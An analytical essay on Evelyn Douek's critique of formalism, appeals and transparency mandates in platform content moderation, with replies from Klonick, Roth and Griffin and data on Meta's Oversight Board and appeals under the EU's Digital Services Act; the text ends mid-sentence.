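# Evelyn Douek's critique of formalism and transparency mandates in content moderation

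## How platforms came to imitate courts, and where Douek started

Content moderation covers the rules and systems an online platform uses to remove, limit, label or rank what users post. Platforms and lawmakers have tried to make it accountable largely by borrowing from courts. They write more detailed rules, give users reasons for removals, allow appeals and publish counts of what was removed. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues that this borrowing has gone badly wrong. Douek calls the mistake formalism, which means treating court-like procedure and easily counted outputs as proof of good governance without asking what they achieve. In Douek's view, such measures can win trust while leaving the underlying system largely unchanged.

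In 2019, Douek cautiously welcomed a court-like body for Facebook, but some of the reasons for doing so later became reasons for doubt.

### How moderation works on a large platform

A policy team inside the company writes the rules, which used to be short. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021), a law review article that recounts much of this history, reports that Twitter's first rules ran to 568 words and that YouTube gave its first moderators a one-page list. Platforms then kept adding exceptions. By 2020, Facebook's ban on female nipples exempted breastfeeding, childbirth, several health-related situations and acts of protest, and its hate speech policy had three tiers, each with its own subcategories.

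Software does much of the enforcement. Matching tools compare a new upload with a database of material the platform has already classified, such as known terrorist footage. Predictive tools estimate from a post's features whether it breaks a rule. Matching fails when the context changes, as when a news report includes a terrorist clip, or when somebody alters the file. After the Christchurch massacre in 2019, people uploaded at least 800 visually distinct versions of the attacker's video to Facebook. Predictive tools have to handle posts that nobody has classified before, and their errors are harder to identify. Douek described the predictive tools in use around 2020 as brittle and easy to fool.

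Human reviewers, many of them contractors, handle much of what software cannot settle. Their internal guidelines break broad ideas such as harassment into small parts that a person can check quickly. A user who disagrees with a decision can often appeal to another reviewer, and a few cases from Meta's services go on to the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review some of its decisions and advise on policy. The company then publishes a transparency report, with periodic figures on matters such as posts removed and appeals received. Besides removing posts, platforms attach labels, add warning screens, cut off advertising money or quietly show a post to fewer people.

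In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content, or about 1.1 million a day, excluding spam and fake accounts. Including them, the total was more than 2.4 billion. YouTube was removing over 100,000 videos a day.

Even if 99 in every 100 of Facebook's daily actions were correct, the company would still make about 11,000 mistakes a day, counting only the times it acted when it should not have. Wrongly removing a permitted post is usually called a false positive, and wrongly leaving up a violating one is a false negative. A count of removals does not include false negatives. Nor does it show how many removals were false positives, so a platform could double its removals without anyone outside knowing whether it had caught more violating posts or removed more permitted ones.

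### The standard picture, and why lawyers like it

Most people who argue about moderation have a simpler arrangement in mind, which Douek calls the standard picture. Douek described it in an interview with Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, a technology policy podcast. In this picture, the policy team resembles a legislature, and its rules are sent to moderators around the world and programmed into AI tools. The moderators and tools apply the rules post by post, and unhappy users appeal up a hierarchy. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, compared the result to a Roman emperor whose thumb decides a gladiator's fate.

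Lawyers naturally see each removed post as a small version of the classic American free speech case. In that case, the state tries to silence someone for something they said or wore on a T-shirt, and the dispute reaches the Supreme Court. Here the platform takes the role of the state. The comparison is legally imperfect, since the First Amendment restrains government and gives nobody a right to post on Facebook. But the lawyers who wrote Silicon Valley's early rules had trained in the First Amendment tradition and brought its habits with them.

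One of those habits was sorting speech into categories. American courts tend to do this, and the category mostly determines the result. The approach appealed to platform lawyers who did not want to be seen weighing the worth of anybody's opinions. They also inherited the First Amendment doctrine that wrongful suppression is the error to avoid. Courts hold to this so strongly that they will strike down a law aimed at punishable speech if it also catches too much protected speech. Douek calls the platforms' early approach "posts-as-trumps", after the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that a right is a trump card which ordinary social interests cannot beat.

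If moderation is a kind of court, the way to fix bad moderation is to improve its procedure by giving users notice of the rules, reasons for decisions and a chance to appeal. These are all parts of individual review, which means checking a single decision after somebody has made it. Lawmakers had an extra reason to favour this approach, because constitutional limits keep them from dictating most of the rules themselves but leave them able to regulate procedure.

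The companies had their own motives. Facebook's head of policy management, Monika Bickert, wrote that there were "business reasons" for a large platform to care what the world thought of its speech rules. A group of academics commissioned by Facebook made the same point more bluntly, writing that disgruntled users open duplicate accounts to get around the rules, or go elsewhere. In April 2018 Facebook published its full moderation guidelines and announced an appeals process. The body that became the Oversight Board was compared to a Supreme Court when Facebook proposed it.

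### A qualified welcome in 2019

Douek responded to that proposal in *Verified Accountability*, an essay the Hoover Institution published in 2019. She asked what such an internal body could do if it were independent of the company's business side, heard appeals and gave public reasons.

The case for a court-like body began with the weakness of the alternative, government control. Governments cannot lawfully ban much of what platforms need to remove, and they cannot keep up with slang and memes that change by the hour. Free speech also exists to prevent extensive state control over what people say. So platforms will go on making most of these decisions. Yet Douek thought their reactive, inconsistent and poorly explained rulings had earned them little respect, and saw two ways a court-like body might help.

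An appeals process could catch bad rules sooner. Under its nudity rules, Facebook had removed the famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack, probably thousands of times, before it censored a well-known author. Politicians and the press then objected, and Facebook promised to rewrite the rule. A working appeals process might have brought the change earlier, in response to users who couldn't get press attention.

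It could also explain decisions to people who would never agree with them. Douek's example was David Neiwert, the author of a book about the alt-right. Twitter suspended his account for using the book's cover, which showed Ku Klux Klan hoods, as his profile picture. Staff explained to him that the company banned such images from profile pictures because those pictures appear so prominently. Neiwert still thought the decision was wrong, but he changed the picture. In 2019 Douek counted this as a gain because, where reasonable people disagree about the answer, the most a system can do is deserve their respect.

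The story also shows that a platform can gain a user's respect without improving its moderation. Twitter didn't change its rule, and nobody learned whether the company applied it accurately to other people, but one user became willing to go along with it. Scholars use the term sociological legitimacy for people's acceptance of an institution's authority, whether or not the institution deserves it. Douek's later work returns to the gap between winning that acceptance and improving moderation.

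Even in 2019, Douek's welcome came with warnings. The Santa Clara Principles, drawn up by a coalition of civil society groups, called for a meaningful appeal, with reasons and a chance to submit new information, after any removal or account suspension. Douek compared this demand with Facebook's figures for the first three months of 2019, when the company removed 1.8 billion pieces of spam and users appealed 20.8 million of its spam decisions, around 231,000 a day. Giving full reasons in every case would overwhelm even a much larger workforce, and spam appeals would take reviewers away from hate speech and bullying. Douek argued that the process a user is due should vary with the kind of content and the harm a mistake would do. Some errors, such as the brief removal of journalism about extremism, might be acceptable for the sake of speed.

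Douek also criticized the figures that platforms published. Facebook reported that it had taken down four million pieces of hate speech in the same quarter, more than ever before, and credited better detection. Nobody outside the company could check this. The number would also have risen if users had posted more hate speech, or if the software had begun removing harmless posts. Without verification, Douek wrote, such reports become "transparency theater". She thought inspection might help. Facebook had let a team of civil rights auditors watch reviewers at work and study samples of wrong decisions, and the auditors made concrete recommendations. The essay's title refers to its proposal that platforms open up parts of their governance and governments verify that the platforms do what they promised.

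### Choosing between errors: the 2021 article

In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek concluded that the posts-as-trumps era was over. Platforms no longer judged posts only by category. They also weighed competing interests, which she calls proportionality, and decided which mistakes to accept, which she calls probability.

Proportionality is the method that most constitutional courts outside the United States use for rights. A restriction on speech must be set out publicly in advance and serve a legitimate purpose. It must also advance that purpose, go no further than necessary, and do no more harm than the purpose justifies. Douek compares a decision-maker using this method to a grocer with a set of scales, and the American judge to a taxonomist. The clearest sign of platforms' shift to proportionality was Facebook's ban on Holocaust denial in October 2020, after the company had insisted for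 years that falsehood alone was no ground for removal. Mark Zuckerberg defended the reversal as "the right balance". Labels and reduced distribution also make sense under proportionality, though they look like half-measures if the only question is whether a post breaks a rule.

Probability concerns how the rule is enforced once it exists. An automated tool acts on a post when the estimated likelihood of a violation reaches a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more violating posts but also more innocent ones. Better technology can improve this trade-off but not remove it. Somebody has to choose the cut-off before any particular post exists.

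Douek's main illustration is Facebook's handling of face mask advertisements at the start of the pandemic. On March 6, 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people exploiting the emergency. Within a month its automated systems were also blocking volunteers trying to sew masks for medical workers, while scammers' mask advertisements were still getting through and Facebook was still taking their money. In June the company relaxed the ban to allow non-medical masks, shortly after the World Health Organization changed its advice and well after many experts had begun recommending them.

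Whether to ban mask advertisements at all is a question of proportionality. In early March, stopping profiteers seemed to justify shutting out some honest sellers. As the evidence for wearing masks grew, so did the harm done by the ban, and a ban that was reasonable one month could be excessive the next. How strictly to enforce the ban is a question of probability. A stricter filter stops more scammers but also blocks more volunteers. Any filter will make some errors of both kinds, so a reporter can expect to find a blocked volunteer or a surviving scam. Douek wanted to know how often each kind of error happened, and whether anyone had chosen that balance deliberately.

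Douek raised the danger that a company allowed to say "errors are inevitable" could excuse any failure. In August 2020, Facebook left up a militia's event page that called on people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". It then emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, accounting for 66 percent of all event reports Facebook received that day, so it no longer looked like an isolated mistake. The example supports Douek's reply that accepting error should begin the inquiry, but it also shows how much that reply depends on information platforms usually keep to themselves.

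Another objection is that interests of different kinds can't be meaningfully weighed against each other. Justice Antonin Scalia once compared doing so to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek granted that platforms are less suited than judges to this task, since they have no public mandate and no special competence in areas such as public health. But Douek made the pragmatic argument that platforms balance interests anyway, and should do it where others can see and object. This is a good reason for platforms to be open about their decisions, but a weaker reason to expect them to balance interests well.

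The 2021 article still kept much of the court model. Douek asked platforms to give structured public reasons for their decisions and disclose their error rates. She suggested that people might forgive platforms for blocking volunteer mask makers if a reliable process corrected such mistakes. She also argued that governments should require disclosure and audit the figures. But the article's own reasoning is in tension with its reliance on appeals. An appeal can restore one volunteer's advertisement, but it cannot show whether the filter was too strict, and it does little about scams that nobody reported.

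In 2022 Douek took the point much further in a chapter and, at greater length, in a Harvard Law Review article. The Los Angeles Review of Books, in *Is Social Media a Threat to Democracy?* (2022), summarised the chapter as a case against the "juridification" of moderation. In the article, *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) asked what accountability should consist of if error is certain, a question the earlier work had left open.

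## The argument that court-like rules and appeals do not fix the system

Douek argued that platforms should be held accountable for how they design their moderation, because correcting wrong decisions one at a time would never produce a good system. Her 2022 chapter, "The Siren Call of Content Moderation Formalism", appeared in a book on social media and free speech edited by Lee Bollinger and Geoffrey Stone. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, the chapter gives two reasons why court-like moderation is unrealistic. People post far more than any tribunal could handle, and the companies running the tribunals have a conflict of interest because they make their money from the circulation of the speech they judge.

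In the Harvard article, Douek argues that moderation on this scale is "mass speech administration", closer to the work of an agency that processes millions of claims than to that of a court. Giving users more rights against each decision therefore produces accountability theater, Douek's term for measures that look like accountability but do not constrain or improve the system. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), a detailed summary by the writer Cory Doctorow, lists the beliefs Douek was attacking: that speech is too special for this kind of management, that platforms must decide about it one post at a time, and that they can and should get it perfectly right.

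### What a single case can't show

A successful appeal shows that one decision was wrong, but not how often the platform makes that mistake or whether the software, the guideline or the moderator's training caused it. According to the review in Jotwell, the platform reverses the decision but leaves the cause untouched, so the cycle continues. Douek accepts that a wrong removal can be an early warning of a wider problem, but an appeals process that only reverses decisions does not act on that warning.

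Some violations aren't visible in the post itself. In the interview with Hendrix, Douek recalled that the Russian influence campaign around the 2016 American election had posted things like Bernie Sanders colouring books, which were hardly objectionable in themselves. The problem was that the accounts worked together and misrepresented who was behind them. Platforms later extended this reasoning to groups that swarm a target with abuse, and to the QAnon conspiracy movement. A reviewer who saw only the colouring book would think it was a mistake to remove it.

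### What platforms decide before anyone judges a post

Much content moderation happens outside the moderation team. Security staff handle coordinated campaigns and resist explaining their removals because explanations would help attackers evade detection. Spam filters delete vast amounts of material with almost no public debate.

Platforms also use judgments made by outsiders. Governments flag posts, and companies share a database of terrorist images through an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Fact-checkers judge which claims are false, and during the pandemic platforms relied on the World Health Organization to decide what counted as misinformation. Douek told Hendrix that it was impossible, even after looking hard, to say how often TikTok removed posts on a fact-checker's word or which languages its fact-checkers covered. A reviewer hearing an appeal can ask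 whether a post broke a rule, but can't ask why a government official flagged it or why a particular language has no fact-checkers.

A platform can also leave a post up but show it to hardly anyone. At moments of expected unrest, such as the trial over George Floyd's killing, Facebook took what it called "break-glass" measures, which slowed the spread of posts and enforced the rules more aggressively. Platforms say they don't use such measures all the time because they catch too much legitimate speech. Douek thought this trade-off was reasonable to discuss, but she had no way of knowing whether the claim was true, which she called "totally unacceptable".

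Lawmakers also influence these choices, often without seeming to notice. They set ever shorter deadlines for removal while expecting platforms to consider context carefully. A platform under that pressure will tend to set its filters to remove too much. Pluralistic says the foreseeable results include the removal of Palestinians' posts during violence in Gaza and of Syrians' evidence of war crimes.

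An appeal may correct an overworked moderator's decision, but it doesn't give the moderator more time or a colleague who speaks the language of the post. In *Procedural Fetishism in the Digital Services Act* (2025), Rachel Griffin, a legal scholar at Sciences Po in Paris, describes badly paid and badly trained moderators making snap decisions, often without knowing the relevant language or culture. Griffin adds that in 2023 most major platforms followed Twitter in dismissing large numbers of safety and moderation staff.

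All this shows that individual review misses a great deal, but not how much each earlier choice matters. Douek herself complains that outsiders lack the data to tell.

### Who appeals, and what it costs

A platform guided by appeals will hear mostly about posts it wrongly removed. People whose posts disappear have an obvious reason to complain, while those harmed by a post that stays up may never see it, or may not want to pursue it through several rounds of review. The Oversight Board once reported twenty appeals from people who wanted their own content back for every one from someone who wanted another person's removed. Douek saw no reason to believe that Facebook was twenty times less accurate when it took posts down than when it left them up. Before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, much of the talk took place in private groups whose members were happy with what they read,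 so hardly anyone there was likely to report it.

Appeals may achieve little even for the people they serve best. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, each from a different user, and 5 percent of the removals, or 50,000, are wrong. If 2 percent of those 50,000 users appeal, and 80 percent of the 1,000 appeals succeed, the platform restores 800 posts and the other 49,200 stay down. If better software and training instead reduced the error rate to 4 percent, the platform would prevent 10,000 wrongful removals, more than twelve times as many as the appeals corrected.

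To match that through appeals, at the same success rate, 25 percent of the wronged users would have to appeal. If 2 percent of the users who had broken the rules also appealed, they would add 19,000 appeals, and reviewers would have to work through 20,000 files to correct 800 mistakes.

The comparison leaves out the cost of the improvement. It also assumes that a lower error rate means better moderation, but a platform could reach 4 percent by acting only on the most blatant violations and leaving more harmful posts up. Appeals might also be how the platform finds what is causing the errors. If most of the 800 reversals involved the same filter, repairing it could prevent thousands of further errors. Even after the improvement, 40,000 people would still have lost a post wrongly, and the lower error rate would not remedy their losses. The example is therefore a reason to work on the error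 rate before making appeals more elaborate, but not a reason to abolish appeals.

Elaborate appeals are slow as well as expensive. A draft of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online platforms, required companies to keep an appeal open for six months. Douek doubted the value of deciding six months later whether a Facebook post should have stayed up. Many proposals also require a human reviewer, but Douek wanted data showing that this makes decisions more accurate, since people make many mistakes too. Government agencies commonly weigh the cost of an extra procedural step against the errors it might prevent, but lawyers seldom do this with speech because they treat it as a sacred right.

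Large companies can bear these costs. Facebook and YouTube already run such systems, and Douek thought a law requiring them would entrench both the dominant firms and their way of reviewing posts. The court-like picture also suits these companies because it keeps regulators' attention on posts and away from matters such as ranking. Douek supported this argument from incentives mainly by pointing to the companies' own lobbying for such rules. The argument does not show that smaller platforms have suffered.

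### What Douek would do instead

Douek thinks the US Constitution prevents the government from requiring a platform to keep its error rate below some number or to prefer one kind of error to another. Her alternatives therefore leave platforms to write their own rules. These alternatives are forms of systemic regulation, which targets the design choices a company makes before it judges any single post.

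Douek proposes separating enforcement staff from colleagues who work on growth or lobbying. Reporting on Facebook had described another arm of the company interfering with decisions after moderators had made them. Users could in theory appeal such decisions, but only some would, and the remedy would come late. Separation is meant to prevent the interference in advance. Enforcement staff would answer to a different chain of command, and nobody whose performance depends on user numbers or political relationships could change their decisions. Banks and government agencies have similar arrangements. This reduces the conflict of interest without ending it, since the same company pays the people on both sides. To address pressure from outside the company, Douek also wants platforms to publish how often governments informally ask them to remove posts, and on what basis.

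Platforms would also publish an annual plan setting out the purpose of their rules, how they intend to enforce them and what might go wrong. Outsiders could then compare the plan with a later compliance report. Douek expects planning to make companies think about risks before they act and leave a record of their reasons. It would also help regulators and other companies learn what works, and give the public something specific to comment on. Twitter, for example, began asking people whether they wanted to read an article before sharing it, and said that 40 percent more of them then opened it. Douek liked the idea but would not require it by law, because most platforms have no retweet button and the prompt might not work in five years. Describing the experiment in a plan would let other companies learn about it without forcing them to copy it.

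Douek wants companies to keep data on their decisions so that someone can check whether the system works. They would disclose where errors cluster, whether labels and reduced distribution are effective, and how design changes affect what users do. Audits can find errors that appeals can't, because an auditor who rechecks a random sample of posts, including ones the platform left alone, can estimate how many violations the platform missed, even if nobody complained about them.

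Appeals would survive as aggregated claims. A reviewing body would look for patterns in all the adverse decisions made under one kind of rule over a given period. For the volunteer mask makers, the body would compare a month's worth of blocked advertisements and might find that the filter was catching volunteers in particular.

An outside regulator would receive complaints, investigate, and punish companies that failed to make the required disclosures. Douek concedes that the package is modest but defends it as a first step. The precedent is the US Federal Trade Commission, which made companies publish privacy policies and follow them. This built up evidence and political will for stronger privacy rules. Pluralistic found the diagnosis "a lot crisper" than the recommendations, which seems fair.

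Europe's DSA already does something similar by making large platforms assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, public health and security, civic discourse, and people's mental and physical wellbeing. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, calls these values vaguely defined and contestable. Douek welcomed the turn to planning ahead but had a related reservation about tying the assessments to harms to society. It is very hard to judge how much harm a kind of speech does, and Douek thought an American law built on that question would be unconstitutional. Douek would instead ask platforms to assess threats to the enforcement of their own rules, such as a hate speech filter that fails in some languages. This is easier to check, but a platform with a bad rule could then pass by enforcing it well.

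### Klonick's reply

The sharpest criticism came from Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University whose 2018 article *The New Governors* was among the works Douek cited for the standard picture. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Klonick replied that no scholar had held that picture. She argued that Douek had drawn it from eight works without explaining why she chose them, and had quoted them too narrowly. Rebecca MacKinnon's 2012 book compares Facebook's policy staff to lawmakers, judge, jury and police, but the same passage describes automated software that looks for patterns of abuse. Kyle Langvardt describes hearings and appeals as lawyers' reflexive answer, but adds that individual challenges won't "translate to anything systemic". Klonick's 2018 article said that algorithms did the vast majority of moderation, and it repeatedly rejected First Amendment analogies.

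Klonick also objected that Douek never properly defined "systems thinking", though scholars who study how people and technology interact have used such ideas for years. To them, a system is a set of parts whose interaction produces effects that no single part explains. Individual decisions and appeals are among those parts, so systems thinking would include studying them. Klonick feared that setting an old wave of reform against a new one would endanger protections that users had only recently won.

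If Klonick is right about the scholarship, Douek can't claim to have overturned a consensus. She also loses her explanation of why lawmakers became so attached to appeals, for which Klonick thinks the press or the lawmakers themselves are more likely responsible. But the case against relying on appeals doesn't depend on either claim. It is based on the volume of posts, which users complain, and how much platforms decide before any appeal. Klonick calls this part of the critique "valid" and agrees that individual remedies often come too late and offer too little. The standard picture can also do damage without academic support, since the DSA gives users individual rights of appeal and several American bills would do the same.

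Klonick corrects Douek's treatment of the DSA, which sets different duties for platforms of different types and sizes and has provisions on automated moderation and design. This weakens the worry about entrenching large firms, at least in Europe. In the interview, Douek had already acknowledged the law's systemic side but regretted that it also kept the individual rights.

The lack of a definition of "quality" weakens Douek's remedies more than her critique, because an auditor has to know what a good system looks like. Douek admits that the term is deeply contested, but writes that the only thing worse than trying to define it "is not trying". Klonick thinks it would be worse to let a government agency enforce an undefined standard over citizens' speech, especially in the least visible parts of moderation. That risk is plausible because Douek anticipates "more specific standards and mandates"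 later.

Klonick also doubts that more disclosure can prevent theater. Ethan Bernstein's research on factories found that closer observation can lead workers to hide what they do. Annual plans and audits might become performances in the same way, and Jotwell's review, though admiring, also warned of compliance for show. Plans seem more vulnerable to this than audits if the auditor, not the company, picks the sample.

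### Trust, and whose rules

In *Content Moderation's Legalism Problem*, Yoel Roth (2023), a former head of trust and safety at Twitter, describes formalism from the inside. Under an internal guideline called the "three-insult rule", Twitter's moderators acted on mild abuse only when there were several insults. In 2019 the model Chrissy Teigen directed a crude three-word phrase at President Trump, and the White House asked Twitter to remove it. Staff debated whether the phrase contained three insults or one, and Roth concluded from its grammar that it was one. Twitter left the post up, partly because of the grammar and partly because it tended to allow harsh criticism of public figures.

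In a later case that did more damage, an account called Libs of TikTok posted false claims in August 2022 about hospitals that treated transgender young people, and harassment and bomb threats followed. Twitter's rules barred calling LGBTQ people "groomers", but the account had applied the word to doctors, who were not a protected category. Roth's team recommended banning the account. Executives, one of whom liked to judge posts "within the four walls of the tweet", overruled the team in the name of applying the rules fairly.

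Roth agrees with Douek that legalistic procedure has failed, and that hearing a few cases long after the event is not enough. The Twitter cases extend Douek's argument by showing that a detailed rule can itself do harm before any appeal. Yet Roth also calls demands from critics such as Douek for clearer standards a "double-edged sword", because firm rules protect users from a company's whims but also show abusers how much they can get away with. Keeping rules simple is also difficult. The largest server on Mastodon, a decentralised social network, had 45 words of rules against Facebook's 18,882, but Roth observed that newer platforms drifted back towards detailed rules once users demanded explanations.

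Roth's remedy is a public editor, a role borrowed from newspapers. This person would have inside access and the independence to criticise the company. They would explain its most important decisions in public and press for changes internally. Roth answers the objection about scale by saying that a few benchmark decisions matter most. A public editor might well earn the trust that Roth thinks platforms lack. But the role again focuses on prominent single cases, and it could make a company better liked without reducing its error rate, which nobody would know without something like Douek's audits.

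Griffin agrees with Douek more about the problem than about what would count as a solution. Both argue that reviewing individual decisions cannot address the choices that produce unreliable moderation. The DSA's appeals may divert money from better measures and make an unfair system look legitimate. Griffin calls this "procedural fetishism", a phrase the legal theorist Monika Zalnieriute had brought into technology law. In *Rethinking rights in social media governance*, Griffin (2023) had earlier questioned whether human rights should be the dominant framework for regulating social media in Europe.

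Unlike Douek, Griffin is mainly concerned with injustice in the rules and their effects. Researchers have found that platforms apply bans on "adult" content more strictly to LGBTQ creators and more leniently to celebrities and conventionally attractive white women. Moderation also fails to protect marginalised users from harassment. Most of this evidence comes from interviews, surveys and close observation, because outsiders have rarely had the data to measure bias across a whole platform. An audit of the kind Douek proposes could expose uneven enforcement. It would reveal less about a rule that falls hardest on a minority even when the company applies it accurately, and the DSA largely leaves platforms free to keep such rules. Griffin turns to the DSA's provisions on transparency, due diligence and the protection of fundamental rights in advance. That means asking somebody outside the company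 to judge whether its rules are fair, a judgment Douek's proposals try to keep the government from making.

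## What appeals and independent review have achieved at Meta and in Europe

Meta's Oversight Board is a good test of Douek's argument because it was the closest thing to a court that any platform had built. Its members include former judges and law professors, and it publishes reasoned decisions. By 2022 Meta had committed $280 million to the trust that funds it. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) assessed the Board's first three years by reading its decisions up to the end of June 2023, its own reports and Meta's responses. Douek could use these documents to judge how well the Board explained itself and how Meta reacted, but not whether users ended up better off. Part of Douek's complaint is that the Board wasn't trying hard to find out.

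### What the Board got out of Meta

Douek thinks events have largely disproved early critics' claims that the Board was toothless or a sham. Meta put the Board's funding into an irrevocable trust, and only independent trustees can remove a member. In one early case, Meta restored a breast cancer post it had removed and asked the Board to drop the matter. The Board refused, because letting Meta end a review by correcting its mistake would weaken the Board's independence.

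The Oversight Board also won changes that campaigners had sought for years. At its prompting, Meta commissioned an outside review of its moderation in Israel and Palestine, which found that unintentional bias had harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Meta also agreed to tell users when it removed a post at a government's request. In response to the Board's questions, Meta disclosed details of its image-matching database and quality checks, although it misled the Board about Cross-Check, a special programme for high-profile users.

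An appeal can sometimes reveal the cause of an error as well as correct it. While reviewing the removal of a post about Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK, the Board learned that Meta had misplaced an exception to one of its policies for three years. The Board feared that many other posts had wrongly come down as a result. Douek replies that in such cases the Board is a "glorified auditor", and that finding a lost document shouldn't take years and $280 million. The complaint about cost is fair, but Douek also wants outsiders to audit platforms, and an audit should find exactly this kind of error.

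The Board's headline figures are less impressive than they look. In its first annual report, the Board said it had overturned Meta 70 percent of the time. But Meta often admits a mistake as soon as the Board picks a case, as it did in 32 of the 50 cases shortlisted in 2022, and the Board still announces that it has overturned the decision. By the end of 2023 Meta had declined only 50 of the Board's 251 recommendations, but it could count one as accepted without doing anything new. When the Board told it to increase its investment in digital literacy, Meta counted this as implemented in full because it would continue rolling out its existing programmes.

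The Board made 45 decisions in its first three years. In 2022 it received about 3,500 appeals a day, or roughly one for every 10,000 pieces of content that Meta was moderating late that year. Helfer and Land (2023) pointed out in *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future* that international human rights courts also face overwhelming demand and depend on the continued support of whoever created them. A body like this can't help most claimants directly, so its influence has to come from its reasoning and the wider reforms it prompts.

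### Thin reasons and uncertain results

Douek's clearest example of poor reasoning concerns warning screens, which cover an image until the user clicks through. In June 2022 the Board approved a screen over a graphic video of a wounded body in Sudan, because the screen let viewers choose whether to watch and protected the victim's dignity. Five months later it rejected a screen over a photograph of what appeared to be a corpse, in a post comparing the Russian army in Ukraine to the Nazis. The Board held that the screen was unnecessary because the photograph showed no clear signs of violence. It listed the Sudan case among its sources but didn't discuss it. In June 2023 the Board approved a screen over a video of Armenian prisoners of war and casualties. It acknowledged the tension with the Russian case but did little to resolve it.

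The three results may be compatible, since some images are gorier than others. But a moderator judging a fourth image couldn't learn from these decisions how much gore changes the result.

The Board bases its decisions on international human rights law, which mainly restrains governments. Meta can't jail anyone, and leaving Facebook is easier than leaving a country, so the Board needed to work out how the rules should differ for a company. Douek thinks it has hardly tried. When the Board let Meta ban blackface, including portrayals of the Dutch folk character Zwarte Piet, the Board accepted that a state could not impose a general ban. It cited evidence of harm but didn't explain why a company could go further than a state.

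Open disagreement among Board members might have exposed these problems. Douek counted minority opinions in 14 of 39 cases and considered that rare. That is more than a third, so the stronger criticism is that the Board usually gave the minority view only a sentence or two, without saying who disagreed or how many.

Douek also criticizes the Board for measuring whether Meta complied with it rather than what changed for users. For example, the Board records that Meta added a definition of "non-medical drugs" to its rules, but not whether this made moderation more consistent. Douek admits that some effects are very hard to measure, and researchers still disagree about what hate speech laws achieve. Other effects should be easy to measure, such as how often Meta applies the Board's rulings to identical posts in a similar context. Meta is supposed to do this where feasible, but neither it nor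 the Board had published how often it did.

The third charge is that the Board avoids the hardest questions by criticising Meta's procedure and sending the decision back. When Meta referred Donald Trump's suspension to it in 2021, the Board criticised how Meta had acted and gave the company six months to decide again. In July 2022 Meta asked the Board whether it should continue removing COVID-19 misinformation. Nine months later the Board told Meta to keep the policy for now and to reassess each of the 80 claims it was removing, after consulting more widely. Douek thought this reassessment was exactly what Meta had asked the Board to do.

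Sending a question back to Meta can be legitimate. Appeal courts do the same when a lower body has failed to give proper reasons, and a company arguably ought to write its own rules before a reviewer judges them. The Board has also acted boldly, as in June 2023, when it called on Meta to suspend the accounts of Cambodia's prime minister. Douek has shown that the Board tended to evade questions in some prominent cases, but not that it always does.

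### Why a rebuke is safer than an answer

Douek explains this tendency by the Board's position between Meta and the public. The Board has no legal power, so only the damage to Meta's reputation would deter the company from ignoring it. The Board would lose public respect if it never challenged Meta. It could also lose respect by challenging Meta too strongly, because the company might then ignore it and make it look weak. One member admitted that "we can't be too tough". A procedural rebuke avoids both dangers, because it makes the Board look firm without forcing it to defend an unpopular answer.

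This has worked well if the aim is sociological legitimacy. Newspapers cover the Board's decisions much as they cover court rulings, and the main legal databases include them. The Israeli Supreme Court has mentioned the Board as an example of the due process that Meta offers. But the Board won this acceptance while neglecting what Douek considers central parts of its job, so acceptance is poor evidence that an institution works. Douek compares the Board to a court under an authoritarian ruler, who may allow judges real independence but keep important matters away from them. Meta kept advertising, groups and the promotion of posts outside the Board's remit.

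The explanation is plausible, but Douek infers the Board's motives largely from its public conduct. Members with different legal backgrounds might also write vague rulings because they can't agree on anything more definite. Douek accepts that nobody can know whether a bolder Board would have gained as much influence.

In *Juridical Discourse for Platforms* (2022), Thomas Kadri puts more of the responsibility for the comparison with courts on the platforms, whereas Douek had concentrated on how scholars and lawmakers spread it. Kadri argues that platforms promote the comparison for their own gain, and that seeing this would help people resist their attempts to block better regulation. Zuckerberg first suggested something "almost like a Supreme Court" little more than a week before his first congressional hearing in 2018, and later held up the Board as an example for lawmakers. Kadri's argument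 partly answers Klonick, who doubted that scholars were to blame for the standard picture. It doesn't show that the platforms' strategy worked, and Douek notes that the Board has not convinced lawmakers that they can leave Meta alone.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Douek hoped that competition from new review bodies in Europe might improve matters. Under Article 20 of the DSA, a user has six months after a decision to complain to the platform free of charge, and a human must take part in the review. Under Article 21, the user can then go to an independent out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must deal with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its rulings. Paddy Leerssen, a researcher interviewed in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* (Jahangir, 2025), explained that going to court over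 a removed post usually costs too much.

Platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that were appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated from the platforms' own reports that they fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025, or 39 percent.

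YouTube reversed 9.6 percent of the decisions people appealed, and the online retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5 percent. Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people don't appeal at random and each platform judges its own work. YouTube's low figure could mean its first decisions were good or its reviewers were reluctant to change them. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", which may have discouraged some people from appealing. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without giving any outcomes.

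Very few users go on to the second stage, out-of-court dispute settlement. They filed just under 15,000 disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. One of the main dispute bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, which started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible, and it had decided more than 10,200 by the end of the period.

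Users won 88 percent of those decisions, but most of the victories were hollow. In 7,378 cases the centre didn't receive the content from the platform and ruled for the user by default, without examining whether the platform had been right. When it did examine the content, it overturned 59 percent of decisions, with large differences between kinds of dispute:

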